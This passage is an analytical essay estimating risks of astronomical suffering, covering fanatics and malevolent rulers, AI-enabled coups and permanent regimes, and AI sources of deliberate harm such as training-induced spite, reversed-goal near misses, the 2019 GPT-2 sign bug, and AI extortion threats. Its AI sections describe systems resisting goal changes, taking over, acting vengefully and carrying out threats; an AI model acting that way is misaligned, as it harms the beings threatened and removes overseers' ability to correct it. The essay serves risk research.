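People with strong dark traits, such as psychopathy or sadism, may be easier to change than fanatics. Althaus and colleagues think many of them are aware of these traits and wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of their own wish to make others suffer. People with dark traits also tend to have self-centred aims, so it would be easier to offer them something in return for giving up their cruelty. If this is right, retributive wishes are both more common than cruelty for its own sake and more likely to last.

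These points apply to fanatics, but most of the survey participants who supported eternal punishment may not be fanatics. They had a few minutes to answer a question that many of them had probably never considered. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the hell statement but only 10.5% met all the conditions, which suggests that much of the agreement was not a settled view. Reflection doesn't always remove the wish for wrongdoers to suffer, since some philosophers have thought about punishment at length and still hold that there is a duty to punish people who deserve to suffer. But they usually want punishment to be proportionate, and it is hard to see how endless agony could be proportionate.

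The share of people who would create endless suffering is therefore much less certain than the survey's margins of error suggest. If 12% of people endorse eternal punishment, one in ten of them would act on it if they had the power, and half of those would still want to after careful thought, the share is 0.6% of the population, or about one person in 170. If only one in a thousand endorsers would act, the share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000.

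One reader of the survey proposed narrowing this range by having the participants who consistently supported eternal punishment talk to a language model, which would ask for their reasons and nudge them towards views more averse to suffering. This might change some participants' views, because conversations with GPT-4 have lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. However, those conversations addressed mistakes about facts rather than differences in values.

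## How such people could gain lasting power

People who want others to suffer can do little large-scale harm without power, and until now that has usually meant control of a state. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues count 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, 181 million of them (68%) in the ten worst episodes.

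Althaus and colleagues consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten. The eight include the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war led by a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China. The other two are King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

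### Who did the killing

Althaus and colleagues also classified the killers in events with more than 500,000 deaths by type of regime and by motive. These events killed 253 million people in total. They call a regime totalitarian if it tries to control almost all of private life, and authoritarian if it concentrates power but leaves people some autonomy.

| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share of the 253 million |
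|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

The rows overlap because regimes that were both fanatical and totalitarian killed 138 million people. The first two rows leave out about 39 million deaths, presumably from killings with mixed or unclear motives.

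The fanatical cases involve totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism. Each of the ten worst atrocities counted as fanatical if fanaticism was among its handful of most important causes. This standard is loose, since several causes can meet it at once. If half of the 174 million people would have died anyway because of poverty, old grievances or rivalry between states, fanaticism would account for only about a third of all the deaths.

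Althaus and colleagues, who point out that they are not historians, also had to decide which deaths were intentional. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin made it worse on purpose. They left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, with around 30 million deaths, and famines in British India, with 25–30 million. Adding both would bring the total to about 310 million. The fanatical share would still be a majority, at 66% if Mao's famine counts as fanatical and 56% if it doesn't.

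The starting date matters too. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, and greed explains them better than fanaticism does.

The economist Mukesh Eswaran (2021) reached a compatible result in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, his own analysis of 1800 to 2020. He found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But in his model the killers basically want territory, and group identity adds to that motive. If he is right, some wars that look fanatical would have happened without the ideology.

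Conquerors can kill on a huge scale without much ideology, as the early Mongol Empire did while tolerating many religions. But someone who only wants land or tribute has no reason to keep people in pain after they submit, so this kind of conquest adds much less to an estimate of deliberate suffering than its death toll would suggest.

### Why deaths are a poor measure of suffering

Althaus and colleagues used deaths as their measure because deaths are easier to count than misery. A death toll counts a quick execution the same as one that follows years of torture, and it excludes prisoners who survive.

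North Korea is the clearest example. Althaus and colleagues attribute a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to its government, too few for the table above. Yet most of its 26 million people live in misery, nearly half are malnourished, and the state runs prison camps where guards torture inmates. The torture is deliberate, but much of the hunger is a by-product of the regime's other aims, and a count of deaths can't distinguish between them.

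High death tolls are evidence that fanatics are willing to do enormous harm, but weaker evidence that they would maintain suffering for its own sake. For example, people suffered terribly in the Nazi extermination camps, but the purpose of the camps was to kill them.

### What a base rate can tell us

The 69% is the chance that a victim of mass violence died at the hands of fanatics, so it isn't a forecast. Estimating future suffering requires the chance that deliberate destroyers gain lasting power. Nobody can calculate that from a list of atrocities, because the list leaves out all the fanatics who never gained power and all the rulers who killed nobody.

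Fanatics have taken over large states, and quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. At their peak, communists ruled more than a third of humanity, though many of the people who ran those states were careerists. To rule out fanatics ever controlling a great power again, one would have to explain what has changed since the 1940s.

The record is much less informative about total or permanent control. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin, Maoist China, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, Iran, North Korea and the Taliban's Afghanistan were all fanatical regimes, and none conquered the world. But even if each had had an independent 35% chance of doing so, all seven would have failed about one time in twenty. The Khmer Rouge's chance was clearly lower than that, but we know this from how weak Cambodia was, not from the count of failures.

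Permanence is even harder to estimate this way. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need an annual risk below one in a million. No government has come close to demonstrating such stability, so the case for lasting power depends on some future change making regimes far more durable than any so far.

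### Whether malevolent people are more likely to lead

People who want others to suffer can gain power through personal ambition as well as through fanatical movements. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They call people with such traits malevolent, and also apply the term to highly Machiavellian people, who manipulate others and care little about morality.

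Their most vivid evidence is about individual dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had a film made of the agonising deaths of men who had tried to kill him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly. These men already had power over their victims, so their cruelty seems unlikely to have been purely a means of gaining it.

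Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. One reason is that narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power and fame, so more of them will try to become leaders. The same traits may also help them succeed, because a candidate who can lie without guilt has more options than an honest one.

Over-representation of malevolent people among leaders could matter a great deal even if most leaders were decent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of people are malevolent and they are five times as likely as others to become leaders, so that about 5% of leaders are malevolent. Among twenty leaders with a real chance of controlling a decisive technology, the probability that at least one is malevolent would be about 63%, compared with 18% if leaders were malevolent at the same rate as everyone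 else. A modest bias in selection can therefore make an unlikely event likely when there are many chances for it to happen.

The evidence for such a bias is not strong, partly because most of the dictators are dead and none took a personality test. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians and journalists may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. They also warn that a correlation between malevolent leaders and atrocities wouldn't prove that the traits caused the atrocities, since political instability or extremist ideology might matter more. They answer that personality makes some difference, at least in autocracies, and cite Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in fairly autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies. But historians and journalists also judged these leaders' personalities in hindsight, knowing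 what their policies had done.

Better tests might not solve the problem. *Reimagining malevolence*, an essay on how to measure these traits, points out that many measures of psychopathy treat impulsiveness as a key feature, although psychopaths who control their impulses may do more harm in the long run. Impulsive people are more likely to go to prison than to gain power. Current tests could therefore miss the people who may do the most long-term harm.

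The traits that help someone gain power are mostly not the ones that make someone want others to suffer. Among the dark traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism are the ones we have the best reasons to expect to be over-represented in powerful people. A narcissist wants admiration and a Machiavellian wants control, and both might be indifferent to other people's pain. A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, even counts people as malevolent if they merely fail to value others' well-being, though such people don't necessarily cause harm on purpose. Dark traits tend to occur together, so selecting for ruthlessness will also raise the share of sadists, but by less than it raises the share of ruthless people.

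The way a country chooses its leaders also affects how likely they are to be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and other upheavals make it easier for malevolent people to rise, and that democracies plausibly select for kinder and more predictable leaders. A hereditary monarchy or a lottery would produce malevolent rulers about as often as malevolent people occur in the population. The chance of a cruel ruler therefore depends on whether leaders take power by election, inheritance or force when power becomes hard to lose.

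### Why fanatics will probably lose

Fanatics start from a weak position. When Althaus and colleagues wrote their essay, they considered only three authoritarian states clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. These states have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its GDP, whereas liberal democracies have roughly 75% of its GDP. The leading AI companies are mainly American, and Althaus and colleagues think the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up with them.

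Dogmatism also leads to serious mistakes. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and its persecution drove out scientists who then worked for its enemies. Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because it believed a prophecy that the final battle would happen there. Fanatical governments can limit this damage by letting engineers think freely about weapons while imposing the official doctrine on everyone else. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons this way, and the Nazis built the V-2 rocket. Such governments can also steal what freer societies invent, and a stolen advanced AI model could make up for years of poor research.

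Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Communists and religious fundamentalists have usually regarded each other as enemies, and both tend to despise moderates. Rival fanatics can still cooperate when it suits them, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years.

These handicaps take time to have an effect. A society that does worse science will fall further behind each decade, but fanatics could gain a decisive technology before the gap has widened, or seize it from the people who developed it. A country with a large economy and advanced AI could also become fanatical, even though today's fanatical states are weak. Its new rulers would inherit what its open institutions had helped to build.

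### Coups and obedient machines

Most fanatics who gained control of a state did so through a coup or revolution, including Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution. Hitler tried a coup in 1923, failed, and then combined elections with violence. A movement certain of its cause will take risks that ordinary politicians avoid, and some of its members will be willing to die for the cause. It can also use terror where its opponents might hesitate.

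This doesn't show that most coups bring fanatics to power, since ambitious officers without much ideology also overthrow governments. Althaus and colleagues allow that fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They put more weight on how much worse the result would be if such people succeeded.

Coups used to require many helpers. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep the country running, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power without persuading an army. The group might come from inside a government or company that already had the most capable systems. AI could also let a group take over mainly by manipulation, with little bloodshed, which would attract plotters who would never have joined a violent coup.

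AI alignment usually aims to make systems do what their developers or users intend. If it succeeds, an owner with cruel intentions could rely on his systems to obey him. This danger is separate from that of AI systems with hostile goals of their own. It would be smaller if several people had to approve important uses of the system, or if the system refused to help with a coup no matter who gave the order.

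Fanatics may also have an advantage in bargaining. A threat to start a nuclear war is more believable from someone who seems to welcome martyrdom than from the prime minister of a peaceful democracy. Fanatics are also willing to sacrifice living standards for weapons. North Korea probably spends around 25% of its GDP on its military and nuclear programme, while many European countries have often spent less than 2% on defence. But 25% of North Korea's $30 billion economy is only $7.5 billion, so willingness to spend makes up for a small economy only where a cheap weapon, such as a nuclear bomb, can deter a much richer opponent.

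### How a regime could become permanent

After a successful coup, the new rulers still have to keep power. Past fanatical regimes ended or softened for a few main reasons. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed some of the worst policies. The Soviet Union collapsed under economic exhaustion and political pressure. Peaceful protest has toppled many governments, including those of the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011, but Althaus and colleagues find no case in which it overthrew one of the most fanatical regimes.

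Advanced AI could make a dictatorship less likely to end in any of these ways. Automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organised, and automated weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. Machines could keep the economy going without workers' cooperation. If medicine greatly extended life, or engineers learned to copy a brain onto a computer, the dictator might never die. A ruler who did die might first hand power to AI systems that would pursue the same aims indefinitely.

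Iran gives some idea of how much a regime can survive without any of this. In January 2026, security forces killed more than 7,000 people during protests, according to human rights groups' estimates cited in Hindustan Times' *Khamenei’s death shakes Islamic Republic, Iran switches to survival mode*. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and eight days later a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. By late November, the son had still not appeared in public, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026), but the Islamic Republic remained in place.

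Iran's government did change, however. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a group of six men, most of them with military backgrounds, who now make the main decisions. Religious control has become visibly lighter, and some restaurants in Tehran serve French wine. This makes it less certain that Iran belongs on the list of clearly fanatical states. It also shows why deliberate destroyers need more than a surviving government to have lasting power. Their wish to make others suffer must survive too, and a change of generation or a struggle among successors can weaken it.

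AI could prevent such drift, but only if the rulers wanted to keep their aims fixed and knew how to do it. They might disagree about which version of the doctrine to preserve, or fear that an AI built to enforce it would act against them.

### Keeping a small share

Fanatics could also hold lasting power without conquering anyone if the world stays divided among several independent powers, as it nearly always has been. Althaus and colleagues report that forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of such a division after advanced AI arrives at 74% in January 2026, up from 67% the previous August. That estimate covers all divided worlds, including those in which none of the powers wants anyone to suffer.

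A small fanatical power could last in such a world only if the others were unable or unwilling to remove it. They would be unable to if defence were much easier than conquest. Nuclear weapons already help defenders to some extent, since North Korea can threaten terrible damage to countries with economies hundreds of times larger than its own. The distances between stars might help defenders more, because an attacker would have to carry its forces for many years to reach a defender who had a whole star system's resources ready.

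Technology that makes defence easy makes a small cruel power harder to remove, but it also makes world domination less likely, because fanatics can't conquer their neighbours.

Other powers might choose not to intervene even if they could win. They might not want to fight a war for distant strangers, or they might value sovereignty too highly. If the victims were digital minds, many people might doubt that they could suffer at all. Governments have also supported terrible regimes against a common enemy, as the Western Allies did with Stalin. However, the powers could set conditions before dividing up space. Althaus and colleagues propose a founding charter that would forbid anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on an unwilling being. Such a charter would need inspection and enforcement, and defences that can keep out armies would prevent both.

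The three states on the list of clearly fanatical regimes have 0.5% of world GDP, so a permanent 1% share would be twice what they have now. If a regime kept 1% of Earth while others settled a million similar planets, it would control only about one hundred-millionth of the total. To keep 1% of the total, it would have to join the expansion into space early or receive a fixed portion under a treaty that divided the resources before anyone reached them.

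### From total control to a 1% share

If deliberate destroyers have a chance p of gaining lasting total control and a chance q of permanently keeping only 1% of resources, their expected share of all resources is p + 0.01q. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration.

| Chance of total control (p) | Chance of a 1% share (q) | Chance of lasting power (p + q) | Average control share, given lasting power | Expected share of all resources |
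|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 20.01% | 1.05% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 20% | 21% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Someone who considers only world domination would use the first row. Adding a 20% chance of a small permanent share multiplies the probability of lasting power by about 200 but only triples the expected share of resources, because the average control share drops from 100% to 1.5%. Combining the new probability with the old control share would give an expected share of 20%, 67 times the correct figure.

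A 1% share of resources adds more to the estimate than total control only if it is over 100 times as likely, which is impossible if total control has a chance of 1% or more. In the last three rows, the chance of lasting power is almost the same, but the expected share of resources differs by a factor of nearly six, entirely because the small chance of total control differs. A forecast of whether deliberate destroyers will survive somewhere would not capture most of that difference.

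The 20% is probably too high. If the chance of a divided world is 74%, a q of 20% would require deliberate destroyers to keep 1% of all resources in more than a quarter of divided worlds, but today's fanatical states are poor and far behind in AI. If they did so in only one divided world in fifty, q would be about 1.5% and would contribute 0.015%. Total control would then matter more, even if its chance were only 0.1%.

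These probabilities must also refer to people who want to cause suffering, not to fanatics or ruthless rulers in general. If fanatics had a 20% chance of keeping a 1% share, but only one in five such regimes wanted to cause suffering, q should be 4%.

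## AI systems and threats as further sources of deliberate harm

An AI system could cause suffering on purpose even if nobody cruel controlled it. Training might reward it for harming others until it pursued harm for its own sake. An error might turn a kind goal into its opposite. Or a system that did not aim to cause suffering might still threaten it, then carry out the threat if its demands were not met.

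Each of these needs a special explanation because, as DiGiovanni points out, most goals an AI system could have involve neither causing nor preventing suffering. A system that took over the world to pursue such a goal might kill everyone who got in its way, but it would gain nothing by keeping them alive in pain.

If an AI system with a harmful goal took control, the goal would probably last. A system that judges plans by its current goals will tend to reject changes to those goals and to build successors that share them. It also has no natural lifespan, whereas human regimes often soften when a ruler dies. For the same chance of gaining power, such a system is therefore likely to have a larger control share than a dictator.

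### How training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, has looked for ways an AI system might become spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts a general wish to thwart others, vengefulness, and hatred of particular groups as spite.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, which strengthens whatever inside the system produces that behaviour. They don't write its motives directly, so if harming others scores well, training might strengthen a motive to harm them.

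AI systems could learn spite, harming a rival even at a loss to themselves, when developers select systems by comparing them with each other. Suppose two systems play a game and training keeps the one with more points. A move that loses a player 1 point and its rival 3 points improves the player's relative position by 2, so training favours it even though both end up with less. Training that judged each system only by its own points would discourage the same move. The pressure towards spite is weaker in large groups. When a system competes against the average of 99 others, taking 3 points from one of them lowers that average by only 0.03, which doesn't make up for the lost point. Spite of this kind should therefore be most likely where systems compete in pairs, or where one move can hurt every rival at once.

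Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who would rather crash than lose will usually win, provided the other driver knows this. Macé and colleagues suggest that training AI systems on many such games could favour a real willingness to suffer losses in order to hurt an opponent. But in the mathematical models they draw on, such preferences give no advantage if opponents can't observe them.

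An AI system could also learn spite from people. The people whose behavior it imitates may retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, and negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must be the other side's loss. DiGiovanni cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in 2023, as a system that showed vengeful tendencies, possibly because it imitated human writing.

Finally, training may fail to correct a punishment that is too harsh. Two systems might cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If neither betrays the other during training, the punishment never happens, so the damage it would do never shows up. After release, the same systems might meet a less reliable partner and punish it without limit.

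All of this is theory about what training could select for, and Macé and colleagues still want to learn how far ordinary AI training actually does this. Human evolution is a rough comparison because it involved many of the same pressures, and it made vengefulness much more common than a wish to harm everyone. If AI training works similarly, vengeful systems are more likely than systems that want to harm everyone.

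Developers could reduce the risk with fairly little effort, for example by judging each system on its own score or by removing vengeful behaviour from the demonstrations it learns from. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work on the systems that matter most, which are those that end up with goals nobody intended. It depends on whether motives acquired early in training survive into a system's final goals. They also worry that an AI system that shares human values might get worse deals from its rivals if it seemed less likely to retaliate. They still consider the measures somewhat more likely to help than to harm, partly because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful a system is.

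Spiteful AI systems are another kind of agent that might gain lasting power, but they affect the estimate only if their spite leads to suffering. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI system gains lasting power with unintended goals, a 5% chance that such a system is spiteful, and a 20% chance that its spite leads it to keep victims in prolonged suffering. The probability used in the estimate is then 0.02%, a hundredth of the chance of an AI takeover.

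### Goals that almost match human values

Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, describes a different danger on his website Reducing Suffering, a "near miss" in which an AI system's goals come close to human values but differ from them in some disastrous way. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has little use for minds, but one whose goals concern minds may create enormous numbers of them. A small mistake about what is good for those minds could therefore matter far more.

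His simplest example, which he calls SignFlip, is an AI system with a perfect description of everything humanity values. Its makers tell it to maximise what humanity values, but a cosmic ray flips a plus to a minus in its memory, and it minimises this instead. By human standards, the result would be the worst possible future. A better description of human values would make the outcome worse. For example, if people had persuaded the designers to include concern for insects, the reversed system would torment insects too.

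In another example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures it makes suffer from depression or other mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per creature here than in SignFlip, because the system isn't trying to produce it. The system would accept healthy minds that met its standard equally well, so the suffering is incidental and the estimate excludes it. If the system had mistaken agony itself for happiness, the estimate would include the suffering even though the system bore no one ill will, because no painless substitute would satisfy it.

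If an AI system with a mistakenly reversed goal had taken over everything and spent it all on the worst outcome, its control share and devoted share would be near 100%, and its severity fraction would be high. The expected suffering, as a fraction of the worst possible, would then nearly equal the probability of the error. The expected suffering would be somewhat lower if the system also spent resources on destroying other things people value, such as art or knowledge.

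Tomasik uses this to raise the possibility that teaching an AI system to oppose suffering could do more expected harm than good. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching the system to oppose suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but reversing that goal could produce nearly the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is one in 100,000, the expected harm is about ten times the greatest possible benefit.

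He calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. The answer depends on how much suffering the future would otherwise contain. If it would contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, teaching the system to oppose suffering could be worthwhile even with a reversal risk of nearly one in a thousand. Giving the system the goal of maximising happiness minus suffering would not help, since reversing that goal leads to the same worst outcome. Only a goal that ignored suffering would avoid this error, and it would have obvious dangers of its own.

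Tomasik concludes that more research on AI alignment could raise or lower the risk of a near miss, depending on how far the field has got. With no research, AI systems would miss human values by so much that near misses would hardly ever happen, and with perfect research they wouldn't miss at all, so the risk is highest somewhere in between. DiGiovanni also counts near misses among the reasons to doubt that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. But a system with no concern for minds might also cause suffering, by creating minds that suffer as part of some useful computation, while a system with nearly human values might avoid the worst kinds of pain.

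### The sign error of 2019

An error of this type happened on a small scale in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and other researchers at OpenAI were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the work. People compared possible continuations and picked the best, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training rewarded GPT-2 for text that the second model scored highly. Training also penalized text that drifted too far from ordinary language.

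When the researchers reorganised their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model produced fluent text that was as negative as possible. The researchers had told the human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so GPT-2 learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

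Such a bug can evidently get past a capable team, and a system trained with reversed rewards can remain competent. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), when training worked properly, raters preferred the resulting happy text to the original model's 88% of the time, so the reward was a good guide to what people liked. When a reward of this kind was reversed, the model learned to write what they liked least. It wrote explicit text because the researchers had taken care to mark such text as bad, which also supports Tomasik's point about describing values more fully.

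We can't infer a probability from this because nobody knows how many training runs had no such bug, or how many had one that produced only nonsense. The output was "maximally bad" by the raters' standards, which is very different from a world full of suffering, and the model could not stop the researchers from correcting it.

A more capable system trained with the wrong sign from the start would probably also reveal the problem early, before it had learned to plan or deceive. The reversal is dangerous if it happens after the system has become powerful, or if developers overlook it for some other reason. A single error must also be able to reverse the system's goal while leaving everything else intact. That is easy to imagine in a system with an explicit formula for its goal, but harder in one whose motives are spread across billions of learned numbers.

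Ordinary engineering precautions should make a simple sign error very unlikely. Computer memory can correct the errors that cosmic rays cause, and teams can write the goal independently and compare their versions. The OpenAI researchers suggested letting any rater halt training, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line. These precautions are less useful against a subtler mistake that all the teams share.

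### A threat that neither side wants to see carried out

An agent can threaten to cause suffering without acting out of spite or making an error. Suppose AI systems A and B each control part of space. A wants more resources and is indifferent to suffering, while B acts for people who care a great deal about it. A demands 10 units of B's resources and threatens to create a large number of suffering minds if B refuses. Creating them would use 2 units of A's resources, but B would consider it as bad as losing 50 units.

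| Outcome | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B gives in | +10 | −10 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −2 | −50 |

Once B has refused, A would do better to back down, since A would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. If B knows that A will reason this way, B can safely refuse. A therefore has to bind itself in advance, perhaps by building a machine that will carry out the threat automatically. If B thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will go through with it, B loses less on average by giving in (10 units) than by refusing (more than 20% of 50 units).

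When A binds itself, it doesn't know what B will do. If A puts the chance that B gives in at 80%, the threat is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 units to A, so A expects to gain by making it. But one time in five, B refuses. B may think A is bluffing, or may have bound itself never to give in. A then creates the suffering minds, and both sides end up worse off than if A had never made the threat.

A little spite would make A's threat more believable. If A valued each unit of B's loss at more than 0.04 units of its own, B's loss of 50 units would be worth more to A than the 2 units A would lose by carrying out the threat (50 × 0.04 = 2). A system that valued B's losses this way unconditionally would attack without waiting for an answer, but a vengeful system would attack only after a refusal, so B could believe the threat and would have a reason to comply. Training could therefore reward vengefulness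 even though it looks self-defeating.

Two very intelligent systems can still fail to find a deal that suits them both, because intelligence doesn't remove every cause of conflict. Each side has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so neither can take the other at its word. Even with full information, a deal can fail because one side expects to become stronger and can't promise not to exploit its strength later. Macé and colleagues treat damaging conflict as the result of a gamble in which each side risks a fight for the chance of a better settlement.

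### Whether threats are a larger source than sadism

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked, said at the time that threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

Threats don't depend on a rare motive. Almost any goal gives an agent some use for more resources, so an agent that only wants to make paperclips could make threats as readily as a tyrant. Threats would also tend to involve suffering, because that is what compassionate opponents most want to prevent. Someone making a threat might target more victims than a sadist would, because the prospect has to be terrible enough to make the other side give in.

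However, a threat works best if nobody ever has to carry it out, whereas a sadist gains only by causing the suffering. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear destruction for decades and never used the weapons on each other. Harm from threats also requires at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about suffering, so a single AI system that controlled the world would have nobody to threaten.

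The amount of suffering per case may also differ greatly. Suppose a sadist with total control would use half of all resources to cause suffering, while an agent carrying out a threat would control half of all resources and use a thousandth of them. If each unit of resources caused equal suffering, threats would have to be carried out a thousand times as often as sadists took over to cause the same total. If the agent used a tenth of its resources instead, threats would have to be carried out ten times as often. The claim that threats matter more therefore depends on their being much more common than sadistic takeovers, much larger than the thousandth in the first example, or both, and there is little direct evidence for either.

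### Refusal, commitment and harmless targets

The obvious response to threats is never to give in. In the example, A profits from a binding threat only if the chance that B gives in is above one in six. If A knows that B will always refuse, making the threat loses A 2 units, so A has no reason to make it.

But refusing some threats can lead to more suffering than refusing none. If B refuses 20% of the time, each of A's threats causes 10 units of suffering on average. If B refuses 80% of the time, a threat is still worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 units to A, so A keeps making them, and the average suffering rises to 40. At 90% refusal, A no longer gains from making threats and the suffering falls to zero, provided A judges B's resolve correctly. A policy of refusal protects potential victims only if it is firm and if those who might threaten them know about it in time and respond to incentives,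 which a spiteful agent might not do.

If A commits to a threat and B commits to refusing all threats before either learns of the other's commitment, A will carry out its threat. Each has a reason to hurry, because whoever commits first can leave the other to decide whether to back down. AI systems might avoid this by examining each other's code before either commits. This transparency would help them reach agreements by making promises easier to trust, but it would also make threats easier to believe.

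B also can't ignore every unwelcome demand, because some are reasonable bargaining or fair penalties for breaking an agreement. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they say more work is needed to distinguish justified punishment from spite. If two systems each regard the other's penalties as extortion, both could refuse on principle and end up in the conflict that refusal was meant to prevent.

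Another proposal would make threats harmless, on the assumption that some will still happen. B could adopt what researchers call a surrogate goal, treating some trivial event, such as the manufacture of a particular useless object, as if it were as bad as the suffering. A could then threaten to make the objects instead. If B gave in just as often as before, A's expected gain would not change. When bargaining failed, A would waste 2 units making the objects, but nobody would suffer. In the example with 80% compliance, expected suffering would therefore fall from 10 units to zero.

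This requires B to respond to the surrogate threat exactly as it would to the real one. A would go back to threatening suffering if B gave in less often, while giving in more often would invite more threats and lose B more resources. A must also believe B's new concern is genuine enough to act on, which may be hard for a human government to show but easier for an AI system whose code A can inspect.

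Surrogate goals work only against agents that use suffering as a means to something else. An agent that wants resources can accept the useless objects as a substitute, because a threat involving them gets it the same deal. A vengeful agent wants its opponent to lose something the opponent cares about, so it would have no interest in a substitute designed to matter to nobody. If training makes AI systems more vengeful, surrogate goals would protect their victims less.

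Spite can therefore raise the estimate both on its own and through threats, which makes it easy to count the same suffering twice. If a vengeful system punishes someone for refusing its demand, the case could be counted under spiteful systems or under carried-out threats. Adding the two probabilities would require subtracting the probability of cases that fall under both.

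## What share of resources would go to causing suffering

The devoted share is the part of their resources that deliberate destroyers spend on causing suffering over the whole time they hold power. It depends largely on whether their wish for suffering can be satisfied. A ruler who wants ten thousand traitors to suffer can spend the rest of his wealth on other things once they are in his cells, while a ruler who wants as much suffering as possible always has a reason to spend more on it.

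### Wants that run out and wants that grow

Suppose three regimes each control 100 units of resources and use 1 unit to cause suffering. The first wants to punish a fixed list of people, which always takes 1 unit. The second always uses 1% of its resources this way. The third has ordinary wants that take 99 units, and it uses whatever is left to cause suffering. At this size, nobody could tell the three apart by how they divide their resources.

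| Resources controlled | Punishment costs a fixed 1 unit | Punishment takes a fixed 1% | Other wants cost a fixed 99 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.000001% | 1% | 99.9999% |

Less extreme preferences lead to the same three patterns. Economists usually assume that people divide their money so that the last unit spent on each want adds equal satisfaction. Suppose a ruler gets 5 × ln(s) of satisfaction from spending s units on punishment, so that each doubling of s adds the same amount, and gets 1 from every unit he spends on monuments. The last unit of punishment adds about 5/s, so he stops at 5 units and spends the rest on monuments, however rich he becomes. If his satisfaction from monuments is also logarithmic, with a weight of 95, he spends 5% on punishment at every level of wealth.

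If a ruler's wants for suffering and for monuments are both linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to him as the one before, he spends everything on whichever is worth more. The share devoted to suffering would be 100% if he got 1.01 from a unit of suffering and 1 from a unit of monuments, but zero if he got 0.99 from suffering.

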